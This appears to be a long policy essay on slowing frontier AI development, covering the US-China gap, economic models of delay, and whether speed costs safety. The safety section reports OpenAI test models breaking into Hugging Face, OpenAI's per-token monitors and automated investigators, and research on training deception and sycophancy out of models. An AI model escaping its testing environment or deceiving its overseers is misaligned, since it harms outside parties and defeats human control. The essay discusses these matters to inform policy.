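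CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. Here it is next to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that was already public:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 41.7 | 78.0 |
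| Building attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 score almost the same in mathematics because the test is too easy for both. On the hardest tests, GLM-5.2 gets about half of GPT-5.5's score. A model can also score higher on a public test if the problems end up in its training data, whether or not the developer intended it. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's private software test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. The gap is just as large on ExploitBench, which is public, so keeping the test private can't fully explain it.

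This is also why percentages describe the lead poorly. Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's figure in October was about 3%. In the table above, GLM-5.2 is 1% behind GPT-5.5 on one test and 47% behind on another. An average of such gaps depends mainly on how many easy tests it includes.

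Comparing public models by release date probably understates how far ahead the American labs are. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, in February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. American companies also test their models for safety more thoroughly than Chinese companies do, which scaling01 thinks could add another month.

Even a perfect backward-looking measure of the gap can mislead, because it depends on how fast the leader has been moving. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year on its index since late 2024. It also found that open-weight models have been an average of 8 points and four months behind closed ones since January 2026. If the leaders covered 8 points in four months, they were improving at about 24 points a year. A follower that still gains 14 points a year would need about seven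 months to reach the leader's current level, even though the measured lag is only four months.

This helps reconcile two reports from the same week in December. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, while Qi wrote that the US was pulling away again, perhaps because American labs now use AI to speed up their own research. Both can be right if the frontier has moved a long way in 93 days. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also expected the gap to grow to as much as nine months.

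In summer 2026, scaling01 estimated when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview. The overall Chinese trend pointed to March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, and the trends of the two fastest Chinese companies pointed to the end of December. A Chinese model caught up much sooner at building complete cyberattacks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's report in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could do this about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. The committee concludes that Americans can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. A five-month lag is not very different from a six-month one, but anyone could now download a model with this ability and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

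### Compute and money

The gap in resources is much larger than the gap in capability. Training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ computing operations, by Epoch AI's estimate. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released four months later, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴. Grok 4 used roughly 120 times as much compute and scored 147.4 on Epoch's capability index, compared with 145.1 for Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 and used about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese model. Epoch calls its compute estimates for both American models speculative, but they would have to be many times too high to close the gap.

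Stanford's index put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion. Comparing this with Chinese private investment would exaggerate the American advantage, because the Chinese state provides so much of the money there. The index also counted 50 notable American models against 30 Chinese ones, a much narrower lead than the one in private investment.

The US has a huge advantage in compute but leads China by only months. This is partly ordinary catching up, since it is cheaper to do something after a competitor has proved that it works. Chinese engineers have also become very good at saving compute because they had to, and China has benefited from copying and from imported chips, both legal and smuggled. The size of the lead counts against the claim that more American spending will make it safe.

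Compute matters for running models as well as training them. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, that country can run many more copies, and run them faster. In a war or an automated research program, the number of copies could matter as much as the quality of the model. Benchmark scores don't measure this advantage, so they probably understate the strength of the American position.

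### Chinese models in American companies

Some American companies use Chinese AI despite the American lead at the frontier. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The Republican chairs of two House committees opened an investigation in April 2026. They asked for documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They published their report on November 20.

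The chairs found that Chinese open-weight models were already common across the American economy, though much of this use is hard to track. Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Chinese models cost as little as one seventeenth as much as comparable American ones, according to the Center for a New American Security. The chairs found no American open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance.

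They fear dependence on the models, which they compare to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American phone companies bought that equipment because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion program to replace it. A model may be harder to remove than a radio on a tower, because anyone can download it, modify it and build it into another product under a new name. Some Chinese developers have begun to require separate agreements from large commercial users, so the low prices may not last.

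This is a real contest, but developing frontier models faster would do little to help America win it. Airbnb could already have bought a better American model but decided it didn't need one. The chairs' own recommendations begin with building an American alternative, which means cheap open models, and companies could still build those if frontier development slowed. A slowdown could still weaken America's position if it let Chinese models become the best as well as the cheapest, so the size of the lead matters here too.

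### What a delay would do to the lead

A government can't tell from the measured gap how much of it a slowdown would use up. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into a part that comes from China's own talent, data and compute and a part that comes from the US. The US part comes through smuggled chips, stolen secrets, help from American models, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If American progress slows, some of that part should slow too.

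Let L be the lead in months, D the length of the delay, and s the share of Chinese progress that depends on new American progress. The remaining lead is

L − (1 − s) × D.

For illustration, take a lead of 7 months and a delay of 3. If half of China's progress depends on copying the US, China advances by 1.5 months during the delay and the US keeps a lead of 5.5. If none does, China advances by 3 months and the US keeps 4. Here is the same calculation with leads close to the measured ones:

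| Lead before a 3-month delay | Left if China copies nothing | Left if half its progress is copied |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka, December) | 0 | 1.5 |
| 5 months (scaling01, July) | 2 | 3.5 |
| 6 months (CAISI, June) | 3 | 4.5 |
| 8 months (CAISI, April) | 5 | 6.5 |

If the smallest of these figures is right, people who oppose slowing have a point, because a single three-month delay could use up the whole lead, though the US would still be well ahead if the largest is right. But these figures measure how long ago the US was at China's current level. During a pause, the US would stand still while China caught up, so the lead should be measured by how long China needs to reach today's American level. That is probably longer than the current estimates if the frontier has been speeding up.

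Pacing would more likely mean a long slowdown than a single pause. Suppose the US halves its speed. If China copies nothing, the lead shrinks by half a month every month, and a 7-month lead lasts 14 months. If half of China's progress depends on American progress, China slows to three quarters of its usual speed and the lead lasts 28 months. A 3-month lead would last 6 months in the first case and 12 in the second. That may be enough time for some useful safety work, but the lead would eventually run out.

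Nobody knows how much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The House chairs believe that much of it does. Scaling01 found that Chinese labs had been improving faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about autumn 2025. Large-scale distillation of American models could explain this, but so could ordinary catching up or training aimed at popular tests. Qi gives more credit to Chinese engineering.

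Oddly, the people angriest about Chinese copying are often those most opposed to slowing down. If the House chairs are right, s is large, and the US would lose less of its lead from a delay than it would if Chinese labs were doing everything themselves.

But copying wouldn't stop as soon as the leader did. A follower six months behind would still have six months of American work to learn from, and it could keep querying the models that are already public. Smuggled chips would keep working too. During a short delay, s might therefore be close to zero even if most Chinese progress originally came from the US. It would rise only as Chinese labs ran out of things to copy, or if American companies found ways to stop the copying. For a three-month delay, the more pessimistic column of the table is probably the safer guide.

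### The missile gap

The US has badly overestimated a rival before. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, photographs from the first spy satellites had led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think the Soviets had four. The US had dozens and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

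Analysts had treated what the Soviet Union could do as a forecast of what it would do, as analysts do with China today. The air force and the missile makers also stood to gain from higher estimates. The Americans of 1960 were right about Soviet aims but wrong about the number of missiles. With China, the main disagreement is about what Beijing intends. Estimates of the gap differ by months, rather than by a factor of a hundred, because anyone can download a Chinese model and test it.

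When Kennedy ran for president, voters feared that the US had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles, whereas nearly everyone agrees that the US now leads China in AI. A missile force also takes years to build, and satellites can photograph the sites, but a Chinese lab could close the AI gap in an afternoon by stealing the weights of the best American model.

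## What slower AI development would cost in growth and welfare

Slowing AI development would postpone whatever wealth stronger AI brings, even if the US were certain to stay ahead of China. AI adds to a country's income when companies build data centers, when workers get more done with existing models, and when new models can do things that today's can't. Slower frontier development directly delays only the new models, though people who argue for speed tend to count all three gains as the cost of slowing down.

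### Where the growth comes from

Data center spending shows up in GDP first, because GDP counts an investment when a company makes it, whether or not it ever pays off. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up only 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Without the boom, however, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown faster, so Furman didn't conclude that growth would have stopped.

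Spending on data centers adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose it goes from $400 billion to $700 billion in a year, in an economy of $30 trillion. That adds 1 percentage point to growth, or less if companies import many of the chips. If spending stays at $700 billion the next year, it adds nothing to growth, even though just as much construction is under way. A slowdown that only stopped the increase would therefore look alarming in the growth figures. But companies build data centers in the hope of earning back the cost, and if nobody finds a use for one, the country is poorer for having built it. Companies would also keep building some data centers while the frontier slowed, since they need them to run existing models for more customers.

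Anthropic's researchers estimated in late 2025 that the models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth, TIME reported, which would double the average rate since 2019. The researchers had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI, then scaled up the savings to the whole economy. They assumed that AI would spread fully within ten years. If it took twenty, the yearly gain would be about half as large. The figure relies on Claude's estimates of its own usefulness and leaves out the time people spend checking its answers.

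Only scenarios exist for the economic effects of future AI models. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek et al., September 2026) models three possible paths for the American economy. Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, expects it to become clear in the next year or two which path the economy is on (Axios, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

| Scenario | What AI does by 2030 | US GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
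|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% of all tasks | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 12% of all tasks, mostly replacing workers | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | Almost all knowledge work, with little human help | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), the economy grows by 15% a year, which would double it in about five years. Korinek and colleagues don't say how likely any of this is. As an AI company, Anthropic has an interest in making its products sound important, though the extreme scenario also includes mass unemployment, which makes them less appealing.

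Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Skeptics reply that new ideas still have to get through procurement and production before they make anyone richer.

Earlier forecasts were much smaller. In 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs expected AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth over a decade, once companies had adopted it widely. A year later, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expected total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labor and capital, to rise by no more than 0.66% in ten years. He estimated that companies would find it profitable to give 4.6% of tasks to AI in that time, and multiplied that share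 by an average cost saving of about 14%.

Neither ten-year period is over, so we can't yet tell from the statistics who was right. But Acemoglu's inputs are outdated. His estimates of cost savings came from studies of early chatbots, and even Anthropic's modest scenario has AI doing nearly as many tasks by 2030 as he expected by the mid-2030s. The Goldman Sachs forecast is closer to what economists now think possible. It lies between Anthropic's modest and substantial scenarios, which imply about 0.4 and 2 percentage points of extra growth a year.

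### The price of a three-month delay

If stronger models would add 1 percentage point a year to growth, a three-month delay would lose a quarter of a year's extra growth, leaving output about 0.25% lower from then on. In a $30 trillion economy, that is roughly $75 billion a year.

If the value of the future is proportional to output, the delay gives up 0.25% of that value. Assuming a catastrophe would destroy all of it, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points. The discount rate hardly matters to this comparison, because the delay and the catastrophe both take away a share of the same future.

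The threshold rises in step with the growth that people expect from AI:

| Extra growth from stronger models | Yearly loss from a 3-month delay | Cut in risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points a year (modest scenario) | $30 billion | 0.1 points |
| 1 point | $75 billion | 0.25 points |
| 2 points (substantial scenario) | $150 billion | 0.5 points |
| 13 points (extreme scenario, around 2030) | About $1 trillion | 3.25 points |

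The rows based on Anthropic's scenarios probably overstate the loss, because part of the growth in those scenarios comes from wider use of models that would still be available during a delay.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If AI adds 1 percentage point to annual growth, a two-year delay would cost about 2% of output. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks the delay would halve it should readily accept that loss. If the risk is only 1%, the delay is not worthwhile, because even eliminating the risk would not justify losing 2% of output.

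This calculation assumes that the economy never makes up the loss, but if researchers keep working during the delay, the next models may be better when they arrive and much of the loss may be temporary. If the disaster destroyed only a tenth of everything, the delay would have to cut the risk by ten times as much to be justified. The calculation also leaves out what a rival might gain during the delay, and it doesn't show that three months would reduce the risk at all.

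It also treats death as only a loss of income. Economists usually estimate the value people place on their lives partly from the extra pay they demand for dangerous work, and a typical figure for an American is $10 million. The $75 billion a year comes to about $220 per American, or $8,800 over 40 years. At $10 million a life, a person should give up that much to cut their chance of being killed by about 0.09 percentage points. Valuing lives this way lowers the threshold by almost two thirds.

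### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones developed two models of this trade-off. In the simpler one, each year of using AI raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI, then switches it off and lives on the resulting income forever. The chance that humanity survives T years of use is e^(−δT).

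Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g,

where g is the extra growth and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. If δ is 1%, another year of AI costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and brings 10%, so society should carry on. If δ is 2%, the cost is 12% and society should never switch the AI on.

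As people get richer, v rises, because their lives are better and an extra dollar is worth less to them. How fast it rises depends on γ, the percentage by which an extra dollar loses value when consumption rises by 1%. If γ is 1, every doubling of income improves life by the same amount. If γ is 2, doubling someone's income cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter of what it was.

With δ at 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. The results for three values of γ are very different:

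| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The AI is equally productive and equally dangerous in every row. A society with a γ of 1 should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, while a society with a γ of 2 should stop after less than five years.

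The reason is that welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. On a scale where being dead scores 0 and the life of an average American today scores 6, doubling that person's income raises the score to 6.5 when γ is 2. Infinite wealth raises it only to 7, so the most that person could gain is 1 point, compared with the 6 they would lose by dying.

Jones's fuller model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at the moment society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. AI raises growth to 10% or, in the most extreme case, makes consumption infinite at once, and it may also cut the death rate in half. Society should adopt AI only if the risk of extinction is below these limits:

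| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In Jones's model, even infinite wealth barely raises the maximum acceptable existential risk from AI when γ, which measures risk aversion, is 2 or 3. This is partly because ordinary growth would eventually deliver many of the same benefits. Longer lives raise that maximum enormously. Jones notes that lives saved from disease and lives lost to an AI accident are in the same units, so the ceiling on the value of wealth doesn't apply.

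These limits compare adopting AI with never adopting it, which is a much bigger sacrifice than a delay. Jones's formulas can also be used to calculate the welfare lost by waiting. If γ is 2 and AI raises growth to 10%, a year's delay lowers expected welfare by only about 0.2%, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. If welfare were proportional to output, the same delay would have to cut the risk by nearly 8 points to be worthwhile. If AI also halves the death rate, the cut required when γ is 2 rises to about 0.6 points, which is still small. For anyone who accepts a γ of 2 or more, the prospect of explosive growth is therefore a weak reason to refuse a year of extra safety work.

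People will disagree about γ and about whose γ matters. With γ at 2, the average American would refuse to run the AI at all if it carried a 2% yearly risk. Someone living on half as much would have a v of 2.5 instead of 6, and should accept the gamble. Jones points out that people in the poorest countries have the most to gain from growth, so a delay that seems minor in California may seem like a large loss to people in Malawi.

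The models treat a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, so they should accept less risk than the tables allow. Jones also leaves out safety research, and notes that delaying AI until the risk stops falling may be best. Houlden (2024) extended *The A.I. Dilemma* by adding pauses to the model, and in 2025 corrected a coding error that had hidden cases in which a pause was the best choice.

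### The people who would die waiting

The medical argument for speed is stronger than the economic one. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI brings cures forward, slowing it down would mean that more people die this way, though nobody could identify them.

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops this argument further than anyone else. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is going to die fairly soon unless medicine improves dramatically. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence would cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people about 1,400 years. Launching it now with a risk x of killing everyone raises life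 expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Some people want a permanent halt, but pacing only delays the launch, so Bostrom's model of when to launch is more relevant. In that model, safety work lowers the risk over time while people keep dying of other causes. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the further drop in risk outweighs the deaths that launching sooner would have prevented.

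If the launch risk is 20% and safety researchers can halve it every year, then with Bostrom's figures the best time to launch is after about two and a half years, when the risk has fallen to roughly 3%. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is less than ten years. He recommends launching immediately if the risk is low to begin with, or if safety work is so slow that waiting would reduce the risk by almost nothing. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because the risk soon becomes small.

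Bostrom's paper has a reputation for favoring speed, but it supports delays at least as long as the year or two that Amodei wants, provided the risk is substantial and researchers can reduce it. Bostrom advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The model may even underestimate how long it is best to wait. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which leaves people with 40 years to live on average, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population each year. Most people alive today are too young to be in much danger over the next few years. With the actual death rate, the best wait in the same example is more than four years.

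In Bostrom's analysis, caring less about the distant future usually favors a later launch of superintelligence, because centuries of extra life count for less while the danger of dying at the launch is immediate. The case for an earlier launch is stronger if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, or if the people who are worst off get extra weight.

The number of deaths a delay would cause depends on how many AI medicine could prevent. About 15.5 million people die every three months. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a three-month delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused. If better models would have saved one in a hundred, the delay would cause 155,000 deaths, and a cut of 0.002 points would be enough. New drugs also have to go through clinical trials, which take years.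 If a treatment is waiting on trials, getting a better model three months earlier may not get the treatment to patients three months earlier.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's position "abhorrent". He is 58, and thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his own chance of reaching 65. He and Bostrom disagree partly about how great the danger is, since Bostrom's model also recommends waiting when the danger is high and research can reduce it.

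Another critic objected to what Bostrom counts. His calculation gives the same answer if superintelligence is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years, a bargain hardly anyone would accept. Expected years of life don't capture everything people care about, such as their children having happy lives and the world not ending. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender of the paper accepted that caring about one's children favors a later launch, but added that caring about one's parents favors an earlier one.

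Bostrom's analysis also leaves out people who haven't been born yet. In 2003 he argued that if future generations count fully, even very long delays could be best, provided they made extinction less likely. He hasn't withdrawn that argument, and says other important factors would have to be considered before anyone could name the best timeline.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations can favor either caution or risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% (with γ at 2). If AI also halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because all future generations live longer too. But this second result assumes that a society that turns AI down loses those longer lives forever. If it waits two years instead, only the people who die in those two years miss out.

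### Can growth continue while the frontier slows?

Amodei answers the prosperity argument by saying that existing models have plenty of value left to use. He estimates that businesses use only 5 to 10% of these models' value, so he thinks diffusion can continue under pacing, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 속도 조절*. If he is right, the economy could get 10 to 20 times as much value from today's models as it does now.

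That is a guess by someone who sells those models, and he didn't explain how he arrived at it. His company's productivity estimate is consistent with that guess, since it describes a decade of faster growth without better models. Netzwoche's *Salesforce-Benioff interviewt Anthropic-CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that the pace of adoption has surprised even Amodei. So adoption may be fast by historical standards and still be far from complete.

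Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think people and organizations change more slowly than AI improves, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). A hospital adopting AI has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and a more capable model doesn't speed that up much. Korinek made the same point about his own scenarios when he told NPR that "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it," it won't have an economic impact (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, 2026).

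If organizations are the bottleneck, slowing frontier AI development would do little near-term harm to growth and welfare. But Kapoor and colleagues don't necessarily want to slow it. They think some of the AI industry's harshest critics and its most excited executives make the same mistake of assuming that capability decides everything. In their view, slowing down can provide time, but removing bottlenecks, for instance by finding faster ways to test drugs, brings bigger gains. They also give examples of the harm that slowing diffusion can do, such as resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

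The weak point in Amodei's answer is that some of the value may be unused because the models aren't good enough. A company may have no use for an accounting system that makes a mistake in one invoice out of fifty, but be eager to buy one that errs in one out of five thousand. In that case diffusion depends on better models, and slowing the frontier slows diffusion too. Better models can also make it cheaper to do what older ones already did.

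The cost of a slowdown depends on what it covers. Developers could keep making existing models cheaper and more reliable without making the next generation much more capable, though in practice the two may be hard to separate. Slower progress at the frontier might even help some companies adopt AI, because they have little reason to rebuild a department around a model that will be out of date in four months. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

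Albergotti (2026) makes a commercial version of the same point in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggesting that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. A developer whose customers have barely begun to use its current product can earn a lot by helping them use it more.

All of this weakens the case for speed more in some scenarios than in others. If AI is roughly as important as electricity, most of the gains over the next ten years will come from diffusion, and a few months' delay at the frontier will barely affect them. If Anthropic's extreme scenario is right, most of the gains will come from models that don't exist yet. A delay would then cost far more money, but safety advocates also fear those models most. Amodei accepts both points. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and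 undesirable", partly because of AI's great benefits, but still wants development to go more slowly.

### Who gets the money

A country's income can grow without most of its people getting richer. US workers currently receive about 60% of national income, and owners of capital receive the rest. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the workers' share falls to 45.2%, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi.

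With the 32% rise in GDP, the economy produces $132 for every $100 it would have produced without AI. Workers as a group get $59.70 of that, slightly less than the $60 they would have had without AI. Owners of capital get $72.30 instead of $40, an increase of about 80%.

This matters for Jones's question about risk because capital belongs mostly to people who are already rich. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth only a sixteenth as much to someone with four times the income. But everyone would share the risk of a catastrophe equally, including people who own nothing.

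The losses are uneven among workers too. Fortune reports that in the substantial scenario, knowledge workers' wages stall while everyone else's rise. In the extreme one, unemployment climbs well above typical recession levels. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) cites early evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. This doesn't prove AI is responsible, because many of those jobs are in industries that also overhired during the pandemic.

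Huang rejects the gloomy forecasts and expects the spread of AI to create jobs, 정 reports. He may be right, and in the modest scenario of Anthropic's model, AI has little effect on unemployment. But the scenarios with the most growth also have the most job losses. His optimism about jobs fits best with the modest scenario, where slowing down would cost the least.

A government could share the gains more widely. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told NPR that growth on the scale of the extreme scenario would give policymakers options "unimaginable today". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes more generous unemployment insurance if job losses are moderate, and considers a basic income or publicly owned investment funds if they are severe. There would be enough money, but it is harder to predict whether voters with less economic power could get a share of it. Any argument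 for faster AI development that is based on prosperity for everyone depends on those voters getting a share.

Slowing the development of frontier models wouldn't do much for workers whom existing models can already replace. The more businesses can still expand their use of existing models during a slowdown, the more the economy can grow and the more jobs can be lost. Anthropic's own proposals include paying companies to replace workers gradually if AI becomes a general substitute for human labor. That would slow adoption and sacrifice some of the growth that slowing only frontier development is meant to preserve.

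## Whether faster development costs safety

If faster development doesn't make AI more dangerous, slowing down sacrifices growth for no benefit. Huang said at Dreamforce that nobody has to give up safety for speed or speed for safety, 정 reports. People who agree with him usually give one of three reasons: companies solve safety problems by building and testing, researchers need stronger models to make AI safer, or customers punish companies that sell unsafe products.

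### Building and testing

Engineers have already solved parts of AI safety, which is the best evidence that it is an engineering problem. In 2023 Anthropic promised stricter safeguards for any model that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Its engineers built classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and the company introduced the full set of safeguards in May 2025. It did this alone and "at reasonable costs", according to Anthropic (2026), and some competitors now use similar classifiers.

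OpenAI did much more after its models broke into Hugging Face. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company isolated the code its models write from the rest of its systems, restricted access to the internet, and extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators raise an alarm about a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

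These safety measures take time and money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors, so a 10-week project without extra compute for monitoring would take about 12 weeks. The new security requirements also caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Huang can be right that safety is engineering and still be wrong that faster development doesn't compromise it. Aircraft safety is engineering too, and manufacturers spend years testing a new airliner before it carries passengers.

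AI is also harder to certify than an airliner. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in other dangerous industries. But OpenAI acknowledged that these arguments are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI becomes complex in new ways at each level of capability.

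Anthropic's attempts to test its models for biological weapons risk are the clearest sign that speed interferes with testing. The models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that they are safe, but these tests don't prove that the models are dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

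When models change quickly, testing them more often can make each test less thorough. Anthropic used to require a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 it changed this to six months, because the shorter interval pushed its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. If the models had been changing more slowly, the teams could have done both.

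### Learning from stronger models

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the argument that slowing frontier AI development also slows safety research, because alignment researchers need stronger models both to study and to help with the work. Results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, and there is now good evidence that AI can do some of the research.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of a model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten. The improvements held up on a test the agents had not worked with, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behavior, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours on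 the same problems, but their methods did less well. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't help.

The contest was a little unfair, since the people had only one attempt. More importantly, the agents worked on failures that public tests can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about the failures that such tests may miss. Suppose one generation of AI helps design the next and judge whether it is safe. Even if the AI is trying to help, its research might look convincing but contain a critical mistake that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developers would then go ahead, believing they had solved the problem. The risk is greatest in work that has no clear right answer and is hard to check.

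These two papers are compatible. AI agents can already outperform people on safety problems where results can be scored, but nobody knows how many of the important safety problems can be scored.

Even if alignment research depended entirely on stronger models, that would be a weak argument for faster development. Researchers would learn the same amount from each generation of models whether it lasted six months or two years, so the pace of development wouldn't affect how safe the next generation was. And some safety work does take time, such as laboratory trials and repairs to a company's network.

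Automated researchers may even strengthen the case for a delay. If agents can do alignment research around the clock with existing models, a three-month delay should produce far more safety work than it would have in 2023. But companies would have to use the agents for that work instead of using them to make their next model more capable. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher and promised the project 20% of its compute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the company disbanded the team in 2024 and had reportedly broken the promise.

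### What customers punish

Huang argues that the market already controls AI companies, and this argument has some merit. A business doesn't want a model that leaks its data or deletes its files, so companies that sell models have good reason to prevent both. Competition can also spread good practices. Anthropic hoped its 2023 safety policy would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

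But customers mostly punish harm to themselves. The victim of OpenAI's best-known accident, a break-in, was Hugging Face, and the models were still in testing, so no customer had bought a faulty product. In September 2026, about two months after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because people were using its new Astra model so heavily (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Demand might have been higher without the accident, but OpenAI had little reason to fear losing customers while it was turning new ones away.

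Customers also can't react until something has gone wrong. Reacting afterward is enough when a search engine works badly, but it would be no use after a catastrophe.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing developers would sacrifice to win. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and m, and chooses a safety effort s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

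A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

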